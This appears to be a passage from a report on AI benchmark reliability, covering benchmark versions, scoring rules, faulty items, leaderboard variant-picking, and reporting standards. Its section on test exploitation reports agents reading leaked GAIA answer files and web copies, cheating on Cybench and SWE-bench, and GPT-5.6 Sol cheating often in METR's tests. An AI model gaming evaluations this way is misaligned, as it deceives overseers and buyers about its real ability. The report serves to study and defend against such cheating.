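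A benchmark can change but keep its name. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Of these, 41 are private, which matches the number that OpenAI's percentages implied earlier.

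Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a marketing company's blog, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on the old Tier 4 and about 72.5% on the new one. The corrections alone could barely produce such a jump. On the old set of 48 private problems, 35% is about 17 right answers. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven of the removed problems and all 12 of the corrected ones, then solved those 12 once they were corrected, it would have had 29 right out of 41, or 71%. Either nearly every correction turned a failure into a success, or something else changed too, such as the effort setting. According to the post, the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, so comparisons within either version are more reliable than comparisons between them.

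An index also has versions, because its publisher can add, drop or reweight the tests it combines. OpenAI's launch table gives Astra 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Artificial Analysis's own page lists 57, probably because the two scores come from different versions. Gemini 4 Carbon received 59 in November, so Astra is ahead of it with a score of 61.2 but behind it with 57. OpenAI's row gives scores for six models, all on version 4.1.1, and Astra is fourth among them. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 65.7.

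METR's time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. The current version uses 228 tasks, up from 170. METR measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Its tracker lists results from the old and new versions separately, which makes readers less likely to mix them by accident. Even within one version, a few tasks can change the result substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, but METR (2026) calculated 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research tasks.

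### Attempts, token limits and failed requests

Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 OpenAI model, twice on the 48 private Tier 4 problems, once through the web app and once through Epoch's usual harness. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems in each run and eight in at least one run. It must therefore have solved four in both. The two runs support three scores: 13% for the average attempt, 17% for at least one success and 8% for success both times. The harness also changed between the runs, so not all of the variation is chance.

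Scores on the same problems may not be comparable if the token limit changed between runs. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the FrontierMath token budget tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out. It then re-ran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so an older model's score may come from a run with a tenth of that budget.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro, three of the 48 Tier 4 problems failed to complete after at least ten retries, and Epoch marked them wrong. The model solved nine problems, or 19%, and would have scored 25% if it had also solved those three. Network errors affected eight of Grok 4's 48 problems, so its score of 2% could have been as high as 19%. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another host, Fireworks, for data security. The model did equally well there on public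 benchmarks, but many requests failed, so Epoch took a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers and retried each until it completed. This method gives a wider interval but keeps failed requests from lowering the score, so it is better for judging the model. A buyer who plans to use the same host will also want to know the rate of failed requests.

### Graders and scoring rules

Two evaluators can publish different scores for the same agent behavior if they use different scoring rules. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long tasks in desktop software, with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. Its partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent reaches, while its binary score counts only tasks that earn full credit. The partial score is meant to distinguish an agent that makes no progress from one that misses only a final verification step.

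*Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports both scores for two models:

| Model | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |

OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and labels it a partial score on the offline set of the August 2026 release. This score is comparable with 53.3%, not 21.2%, but only if both tests used the same tasks, which can't be assumed. *RSIAgent* (2026), which used the same release, reports that the offline set has 82 tasks, while the full benchmark has 108. Setup failed for one of the 82, and the researchers counted that task as zero, which can lower a score by up to 1.2 points.

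When a source gives both scores, the reader can separate completed tasks from partial progress on the rest. If B is the binary score and P the partial score, the average credit on unfinished tasks is (P − B)/(1 − B). For Qwen-CUA-Max this is (0.533 − 0.212)/0.788, or 41%. Someone who needs complete results would get them on about a fifth of tasks.

Some reliability formulas also don't work with partial credit. Outcome consistency assumes that each run passes or fails. An agent that earns exactly half the credit on every run is perfectly consistent, but putting its average score of 0.5 into the formula (2p̂ − 1)<sup>2</sup> would give a consistency of 0. Calculating consistency or pass^k from partial-credit scores therefore requires a pass mark, which the report should state.

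The scoring rule includes any statistical method used to turn results into a headline figure, such as the logistic curve behind METR's time horizons. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve too flat. The strongest models have few tasks beyond their horizon to constrain the curve, so the flatter curve reached 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although their results on the tasks had not changed. It had less effect on older models, so a reader who compared an uncorrected figure for a new model with a corrected one for an old model would overstate progress.

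Other reasonable choices of curve matter even more. METR found that they could lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and double some 80% horizons. In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. 50% horizons can therefore rank two models in the wrong order even when the same method produced both.

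### Faulty items

A task with a wrong stored answer lowers accuracy and pushes some reliability figures up and others down. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance of solving any task and always states 90% confidence. It attempts 50 tasks, but on 12 of them the grader rejects every correct solution.

| Figure | Sound grading | 12 of 50 tasks always marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 68% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.22 |
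| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| pass^5 | 59% | 45% |
| Outcome consistency, bias removed | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The agent looks badly overconfident although its calibration is perfect. Its consistency appears to improve, since a task nobody can pass gives the same outcome every time. A robustness ratio would stay about the same, because the 12 tasks lower both accuracies by the same proportion. Discrimination usually falls. If a grader wrongly rejected a random 24% of the earlier model's right answers, the model's AUROC would drop from 0.75 to about 0.63.

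Results from the airline tasks of τ-bench roughly match the invented example. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the 24 faulty tasks, some of which had ambiguous instructions, calibration improved most. Accuracy also rose for all agents and safety for almost every agent, while consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. Ambiguous tasks can instead lower consistency if an agent alternates between two sensible readings and the grader accepts only one. The 24 faulty tasks may also have been harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the errors.

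Faulty tasks can distort comparisons between models even when every model is given the same ones. When a task's grading rejects correct answers, strong models lose more points than weak ones. If 12 of 50 tasks have this fault, an agent that would otherwise score 90% loses 22 points and one that would score 50% loses 12, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 30.

How an evaluator repairs faulty items also affects whether scores can be compared. In January 2026, Epoch found problems with two Tier 4 items. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch could regrade the stored answers, and five model configurations gained a point. The other had an error in the question, so Epoch had to run it again, but did so only for models that had scored above 10%. On a public problem with a misprint, several models had correctly answered the question as printed rather than the one the author intended.

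### How many published results can be checked

The procedure works only if evaluators publish their settings, and most don't. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined existing databases of evaluation results into one collection. On 4 June 2026 it held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The researchers reviewed 52 papers to list the details a report should include, then automatically checked which of those details each record contained.

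| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Only one party has reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Organisations' scores differ by more than a 5% threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups with scores from several organisations |

The basic settings are temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agent benchmarks, they also include two details of the test plan and its limits, which are always missing. Requiring temperature is debatable because evaluators often can't set it for reasoning models. But dropping it would barely change the result, since the token limit alone is missing from 95.6% of the combinations.

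For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside party, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside parties' records contained an average of 16.6% of them. Some settings may be missing because much of the database was copied from leaderboards, and whoever copied a score may have left out a setting that the original page gave in a footnote.

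The 51.9% figure is easy to misread because it refers to 94 of 181 groups, a tiny part of the collection. Among all pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporter, Reuel and colleagues found a difference above the threshold in only 7.2%. On MMLU-Pro, they flagged six of the 166 models that had results from at least two organisations.

The threshold also does not account for chance, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two organisations each run the same agent once on the same 48 tasks, and that the run variance is 0.05, as estimated earlier for the best agents. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.05/48), or 4.6 percentage points. If the threshold means five percentage points, about 27% of such pairs would exceed it even if the methods were identical. With 1,000 tasks, almost no pairs would exceed it.

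Chance can't explain the largest gaps between reported scores. Three organisations reported scores from 84.7% to 98.9% for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported 20.9% and another 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so those two scores may be for different models. Reuel and colleagues also warn that their software can mix up benchmarks that have ambiguous names, which would create false disagreements.

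The collection is also limited to what volunteers contributed and what the software could collect, so it is not a random sample of published results. It has too many English-language benchmarks and leading models. The percentages describe this collection well, but they are only a rough guide to evaluation reports in general. The gap in basic settings is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but the rate of disagreement could be very different in another sample.

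### The same settings or the best settings

Even evaluators who document everything have to decide whether to give all models identical settings or to use the settings that work best for each one. ARC Prize used to test every model with one simple harness, arguing that this makes comparisons fairer and weaknesses easier to see. OpenAI replied that its models learn in training to build on their earlier reasoning, and that its products let them do so. On this view, a harness that discards that reasoning tests a version of the model that customers never use.

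OpenAI is right that identical settings aren't neutral, since any interface will suit some models better than others. Giving every model the same budget isn't neutral either. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models up to $300 for each of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. This is a sensible way to compare what customers get for their money, but a cheap model can use far more tokens than an expensive one, and the result could change whenever a provider changes its prices.

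Best settings have the opposite weakness, because developers know their own models best and have more reason to tune them. Strands Agents, a vendor of software for building agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. Comparing that score with Astra's 99.9% would require testing on the same semi-private games. If the score held up there, Astra would lead Opus 5 only on the Standard harness.

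OpenAI's launch table mixes the two approaches. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions similar to those in its coding product, though it says it did not optimise them for the test. On BenchCAD, the Claude scores come from a version with three changes described in Anthropic's system card. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI used Claude scores from the official settings rather than from Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. Each choice may be defensible, but the rows are not all the same kind of comparison.

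Testing models with identical settings can show which one does better through a particular interface. A system's score with its best settings gives a lower bound on what it can do. Astra's 99.9% shows that it can play these games about as efficiently as people when it keeps its reasoning, and its 62.7% is the figure to use when comparing it with models tested on the Standard harness. ARC Prize now plans to publish both, and the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe the two harnesses. For a safety assessment, the best-settings score is more informative, because a weak harness could hide a dangerous ability.

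A buyer needs a third test, run with the harness, effort setting and host that the company will use. This matters even more for reliability than for accuracy. An agent that loses its reasoning between steps may be inconsistent in ways it would not be in the developer's own product, and a company that builds its own harness could unknowingly introduce the same fault.

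## How headline metrics are gamed and what guards against it

Evaluators can publish different scores for the same model even when they all test it in good faith. A developer or a model can also raise a score without making the system more reliable. This happens in four main ways: a developer publishes only its best results, a developer trains a model on the test or specifically to do well on it, a model exploits a flaw in the test during a run, or a model's behaviour happens to suit the scoring formula.

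Developers deliberately choose which results to publish, although they may not mean to mislead anyone. They may train a model on a test deliberately, or by accident because the questions appear in text collected from the web. A model can also exploit a test without its developer planning or even noticing it. An agent's behaviour can suit a metric's formula without anyone intending it. For example, a weak agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency.

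### Publishing the best of several variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Arena, the leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Between January and March 2025 they found 27 unreleased variants on the site from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A developer could see each variant's score in private, release the variant it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished. The paper's conference version adds that the model released after the 27 tests took second place. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

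As with the best of several effort settings, picking the best score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests two such variants, and each measured score has a standard error of σ. The gap between the two scores averages 1.13σ, and the higher score lies half that gap above their mean, so publishing it adds 0.56σ on average. The gain grows slowly as the number of variants rises:

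| Equal variants tested | Average gain | Benchmark of 165 items, one run each | Arena rating with a margin of ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.0 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.7 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 3.5 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 3.9 points | 11 points |

The benchmark column uses the run variance of 0.05 estimated earlier for the best agents. It leaves out item variance because the same items are hard for equally capable variants, so their scores differ only by chance between runs. With five runs per item, the gains in that column would shrink by more than half.

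Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about ±21 points, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the expected noise. With margins that wide, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. Even so, a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

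Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about 3% of pairs, so one variant was probably better at winning votes. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that Singh and colleagues confuse the gain from choosing a better variant with luck. According to the note, helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose, and the gain from luck disappears as new votes come in.

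The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Arena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which agrees with the table. Singh and colleagues report about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Those figures require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. Arena is therefore right that the simulated gain depends on the spread the researchers assume, and its estimate of the gain from luck is more credible.

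But Arena's reply does not remove the incentive to game the leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this incentive is strong when developers can test dozens of models and hide most of the scores, and that readers lose useful information about how well those developers are doing. A variant that is truly better at winning votes may not be better at anything else. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the version that Meta had released for download to the leaderboard.

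Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, it promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Its April 2026 policy drops the ten-variant condition but doesn't specify how many new votes are enough. If Arena pools old and new votes, an 11-point gain from luck after 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points after another 2,000. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, and nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

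Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. The 2026 policy still lets developers test as many unreleased variants as Arena has room for, withdraw them and receive the results privately. The new votes remove most of the luck from a published rating, but readers still can't see how many variants the developer tried.

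### Training towards the test

Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of a model on equal amounts of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little. Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on Arena's own ratings. Still, a large gain on one test with little gain elsewhere is what one would expect when a developer has trained towards that test.

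Developers have unequal access to such data. Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4% of Arena's data went to the makers of proprietary models, with about a fifth of the total going to OpenAI and almost as much to Google. Arena replied that the paper's figure of 8.9% for open models was wrong and that the correct figure was 40.9%. The 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models whose weights alone are public gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

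### How GAIA's answers leaked

A model can also come across the answers during the test itself. NIST distinguishes this from contaminated training data and notes that it can happen even with a benchmark newer than the model. The Princeton team reports on its tracker that it found three such leaks when it audited the software for its GAIA tests.

The worst leak was a file that held the input and correct answer for each GAIA task. The software passed the agent only the input, but the agent could open the folder containing the file, so the team removed the answers from the file. The second leak was the benchmark's name, which appeared in the paths of files attached to the tasks. An agent could infer from the name that it was taking a well-known test, so the team removed it. The third leak was on the web, where other people had posted copies of GAIA with its answers. In many cases, the agent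 went straight to one of these copies. The team couldn't cut off the internet because many GAIA questions require browsing, so it blocked the common sites that host the benchmark.

During the same audit, the team fixed faults that had made the test too hard. For example, a missing software component had made the agent fail every spreadsheet task, and the agent could read files but had no matching way to write them. Fixing these faults raises scores while closing the leaks lowers them, so the net change in an agent's score doesn't show how much the leaks had helped.

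Leaked answers can distort reliability figures more than they distort accuracy. If an agent with a 0.6 chance of solving any task finds the answer every time on 10% of the tasks, its accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, but its pass^5 rises from 8% to 17%. Success on reworded requests rises too, because a leaked answer remains correct however the request is worded.

### When a model exploits the test

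The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that has since been renamed, searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement, regardless of the model's intent. They distinguish two kinds of cheating: finding the solution somewhere it should not have been available, and satisfying the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

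At least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, succeeded through cheating. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% succeeded by using leaked solutions and at least 0.2% by exploiting the grader. Rates that low matter only for very small leads, such as the 0.3 points by which GPT-6 Astra led on DeepSWE. On CAISI's internal test of real software vulnerabilities, the rate was at least 4.8%, enough to reorder models that score within a few points of each other.

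Cheating had a far larger effect when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. Sol's 50% time horizon depended on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
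|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The standard interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other estimates because it accounts for chance error under one counting rule but not for the choice of rule. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the runs removed all the data for several long tasks that would have helped METR most in estimating the horizon.

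Counting cheating as failure is the most useful rule for a buyer, because a run that exploits the test doesn't deliver the required work. The rule may understate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Discarding those runs overstates ability if models cheat mainly on tasks they would otherwise fail. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could find a different rate for the same model.

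A grader that checks only the end state also gives full credit to runs that broke the required procedure. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that researchers who checked for such violations found them in 27% to 78% of reported successes.

### Behaviour that suits the formula

Each reliability metric is easy to game, but most ways of gaming one lower some other figure. Publishing the two figures together therefore reveals the gaming without an investigation. The table lists these pairs.

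| Metric | Cheapest way to raise it | Companion figure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Guess whenever unsure | Error rate |
| pass^k | Report a small k | The value of k, with first-attempt accuracy |
| Outcome consistency | Fail every task every time | Accuracy |
| Path consistency | Follow one fixed script for every request | Accuracy |
| Resource consistency | Always use the whole budget | Average cost per task |
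| Robustness ratio | Do badly before the disturbance as well | Accuracy in both conditions |
| Low calibration error | State the average success rate every time | AUROC (discrimination) |
| AUROC | Test on a mix of trivial and impossible tasks | AUROC within each level of difficulty |
| 1 − Brier score | Raise accuracy and state a constant confidence | Confidence skill score |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | Decline all but the easiest | Coverage (the share of questions attempted) |
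| Compliance with rules | Take no action | Accuracy and abstention rate |
| Mildness of harm (the "harm severity" score) | Add many trivial violations | Number of severe violations |

An evaluator can cause some of these effects without changing the model. For example, including many obviously easy or obviously hopeless tasks in the test raises AUROC, because a model can then rank its successes above its failures by difficulty alone.

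New metrics need the same scrutiny. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that Arena redefined its measure of how reliably models use the command line, and that many models' scores shifted. The measure now counts failures per call, so a session without failures improves a model's score. A model could also improve its score by making many trivial calls that can't fail. The number of calls per completed task would reveal this.

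Companion figures don't help when the answers have leaked, because a model that looks up answers can raise its accuracy, pass^5 and success on reworded requests together. If it is also confident in the answers it finds, its confidence skill score improves too. Detecting this requires safeguards around the test.

### Withheld and fresh questions

Keeping the questions secret protects against training on them. NIST does this in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which it announced on 27 July 2026, according to PYMNTS. Organisations contribute unpublished datasets and a task to perform on them, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests. NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty, which most of the launch tables described earlier lack.

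The programme is still small. It opened with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page describes all three tests as image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST warns readers in its *FAQs* not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. For now, AITE is of little use to a company choosing a customer-service agent. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, at a pace that depends on NIST's capacity and how many organisations take part.

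Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from looking for faulty questions, which readers of public benchmarks have found in large numbers. The questions may not stay secret either. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer who runs its model on its own servers can collect every prompt Arena sends it. A developer can also collect the questions from a private test that an evaluator runs through the developer's interface, unless it agrees not to keep them. Secrecy also doesn't prevent a developer from submitting ten variants and publicising the best one, so the evaluator also has to limit submissions or publish every result.

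Writing fresh questions for each round removes the need to keep old ones secret, but the new questions may be harder or easier. Comparing scores on the two sets can reveal overfitting only if the sets are large. Suppose a model scores 80% on 165 old questions and 70% on 165 new ones. The 95% interval for the drop is about 1 to 19 points, and harder questions could account for part of any real drop. Testing several models on both sets helps, because a change in difficulty should affect all their scores, while overfitting should affect some much more than others.

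### Reading the records and closing loopholes

Transcript review, in which people or AI models read the full record of each run, is the main defence against exploits. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, then checking the flags by hand and refining the reviewers' instructions. CAISI combines the verdicts of several reviewer models, and found the models more reliable when it gave them each task's intended solution.

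Suppose 20 of 2,000 runs contain an exploit, and the AI reviewer catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the honest runs. It will flag 18 real exploits and about 40 honest runs. A person then has to check 58 records instead of 2,000, which is manageable. Counting every flagged run as a failure without this check could lower the model's score by up to two percentage points for runs in which it did nothing wrong.

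*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, shows how an evaluator can make such a review checkable. AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each counted finding against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grader. The researchers counted an attempt at gaming only if the commands themselves showed its purpose. They didn't require stated reasoning, because models differ widely in how much they reveal. Attempts that failed or that the agent later reversed still counted. The researchers released the list of attempts and 11 borderline cases they had left out, so readers can apply a stricter rule.

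Evaluators can prevent some exploits by restricting what an agent can reach, though this makes the test less realistic. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software, which is legitimate. It now runs programming tests offline and allows software installation and approved sites in security tests. Clear rules also help. CAISI had never told models that they couldn't look up the Cybench answers online, and on another benchmark it had banned research that a human expert would normally do. After it rewrote the rules, its reviewers also raised fewer false alarms.

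### Preregistration and independent reruns

Choosing metrics, prompts and exclusions after seeing the results has the same effect as picking the best of several variants. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, describes preregistration as a remedy in its guide *Best Practice*. With preregistration, evaluators document, review and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they start working with the model. For a reliability report, the plan should fix k, the disturbances, the treatment of exploits and the rule for excluding faulty tasks.

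The guide also tells evaluators to adjust their prompts and settings on one set of items and report results from another. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though a large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning. On a benchmark with 165 items, this would leave 33 to 50 for the reported score. At 80% accuracy with one run per item, the 95% interval would widen from ±6 points to between ±11 and ±14. An evaluator with a small benchmark would do better to tune on a different one. Preregistration also can't reveal tests that someone planned but never published, unless the plans are public.

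An independent rerun is the most direct check on selective publication, because a lucky score will usually fall when someone repeats the test. It is less useful against leaked answers. Anyone who had rerun Princeton's original GAIA software would have given the agent the same file of answers and gotten similarly inflated results. A second evaluator should therefore use its own software or audit the original before running it.

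Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve METR's report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of this review, which it understood to be a check for confidential material. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

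## How a common set and a reporting rule could be agreed

Developers and evaluators would have to agree on a common set of reliability figures and a rule for reporting any figure with its margin of error. The common set requires extra runs, but the rule adds almost no work because evaluators can calculate a margin from a single run of a benchmark. Public bodies published several guides to AI evaluation in 2026, but evaluators could follow all of them and still report figures that readers can't compare.

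### What existing guidance covers

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents, on 30 January 2026. The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, NIST recommends in the draft that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors. The draft mainly concerns capability, though NIST notes that many practices also apply to properties such as robustness.

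Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make reliability an evaluation objective in its own right. It points out that NIST's general framework for managing AI risk already treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI. The draft presents the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision, while the comment asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. It also asks that evaluators report how much results vary between runs of each task, how they change when the wording or conditions change, and how bad the worst failures are.

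The researchers also suggest collecting structured reports of failures in use, as aviation does, and matching each failure to a reliability property. These reports could provide the missing evidence on whether poor scores before release predict failures afterwards.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its guide in July 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) traces the work to a meeting with industry in December 2025, so the ten members took about eight months to agree on a text. In one sentence on reporting uncertainty, the guide recommends "appropriate uncertainty quantification", such as standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalent, credible intervals. Any of the four margins calculated earlier for a single result, from ±0.7 to ±5.5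 points, could meet that recommendation.

The Network left agent evaluations and the interpretation of results out of the guide's scope. For agent evaluations, it referred readers to other sources, including the work of Rabanser and colleagues. It also left open which practices an evaluator with little money should put first.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED) in a series by Network members, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and defines them as covering performance on similar questions. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula. ISED adds that a second model with 87 right answers may be no better, because the two intervals overlap. Overlap is generally a poor test of whether two models differ, but a paired test couldn't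 confirm a lead of four questions in 100 either.

The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to developers that sign it. The Network notes that its Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. A developer could hardly demonstrate reproducibility without recording its settings. But because these requirements concern the quality of the test, a developer could meet all three without publishing any particular reliability figure.

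Standards bodies have worked on related definitions and methods. ISO/IEC's draft standard 24029-3, on the robustness of neural networks, notes that an existing standard classes robustness as part of reliability. NIST has outlined a broader document on AI testing, intended to fit with ISO/IEC's standards. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has come closer to a common headline metric. Its AILuminate benchmark grades chat models on a five-level scale, from poor to excellent, by how rarely they produce harmful answers. The grade covers one kind of failure and does not measure whether a model can repeat its successes.

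### Shared records, mandatory disclosure and outside tests

Converting existing results into a common format would make reports easier to compare without a new rule. Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, is a data format and a public collection of evaluation results. According to Reuel and colleagues, the format can record overall scores, results for single items, the settings, and whether the developer or an outside party ran the test. Software converts results from common testing tools, so evaluators don't have to enter them by hand. The item results matter most for uncertainty, because a reader can use them to run a paired test or calculate an interval or, if the evaluator repeated the runs, pass^k.

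Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards, which combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. A reader can see whether settings are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported a score and whether other reports of it differ. Policymakers get a plain-language version, with statements such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The cards show gaps but give no grades, pass marks or rankings, and evaluators may leave fields empty. Reuel and colleagues didn't want to give evaluators another form to fill in by hand, because few had taken up earlier ones.

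This approach is weak because it doesn't require anyone to supply missing information. The cards already show that 96.5% of results in the collection lack a basic setting, but developers will care only if buyers look at the cards. The check for missing settings also doesn't cover margins of error, so a result could pass without one.

If disclosure were mandatory, no developer would be at a disadvantage for publishing intervals, and developers already have the item results needed to calculate them. But officials would have to define the figures in advance, and ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Full disclosure can also do harm, since published questions may end up in training data and some security tests contain dangerous information. ISED therefore suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and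 for the developer. In a reliability report, the public could see the scores, margins of error and numbers of runs, while a trusted evaluator could receive the item results and check the calculations.

Large buyers can demand disclosure without waiting for a law. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, began working with NIST on evaluation guidelines and checklists that other agencies could adopt. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the GSA had also drafted a contract clause on the government's right to evaluate AI systems. The GSA did not tell FedScoop whether it would publish its assessments.

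Under disclosure rules, developers still run their own tests. An outside evaluator can test every model with the same items, harness and scoring rule, and has less reason to favour one of them. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that NIST's AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing before and after release. However, these tests focus on national security rather than everyday business uses.

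An independent evaluator may also leave out margins. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST gave a margin for each model's overall rating, such as 800 ± 28 for DeepSeek, but none for the percentages on nine benchmarks in the same table.

A shared format is the best starting point because it takes little effort and doesn't require agreement on the metrics. Buyers can then give developers a reason to complete the records, and outside testers can check whether the entries are true.

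### Obstacles to agreement

The first developer to publish wide intervals could look worse than its competitors. A buyer who sees "80% ± 5.5" beside a rival's plain "81%" may think the second figure is more certain as well as higher. A rule that required an interval without defining it would not solve this, because developers could publish a narrower margin that covers only the tested items.

Leaderboard operators can add margins of error to every model's results at once, as Arena and METR do, so that no developer has to be the first to report them. Developers may also have less to lose than they fear, because an interval helps any model that is slightly behind.

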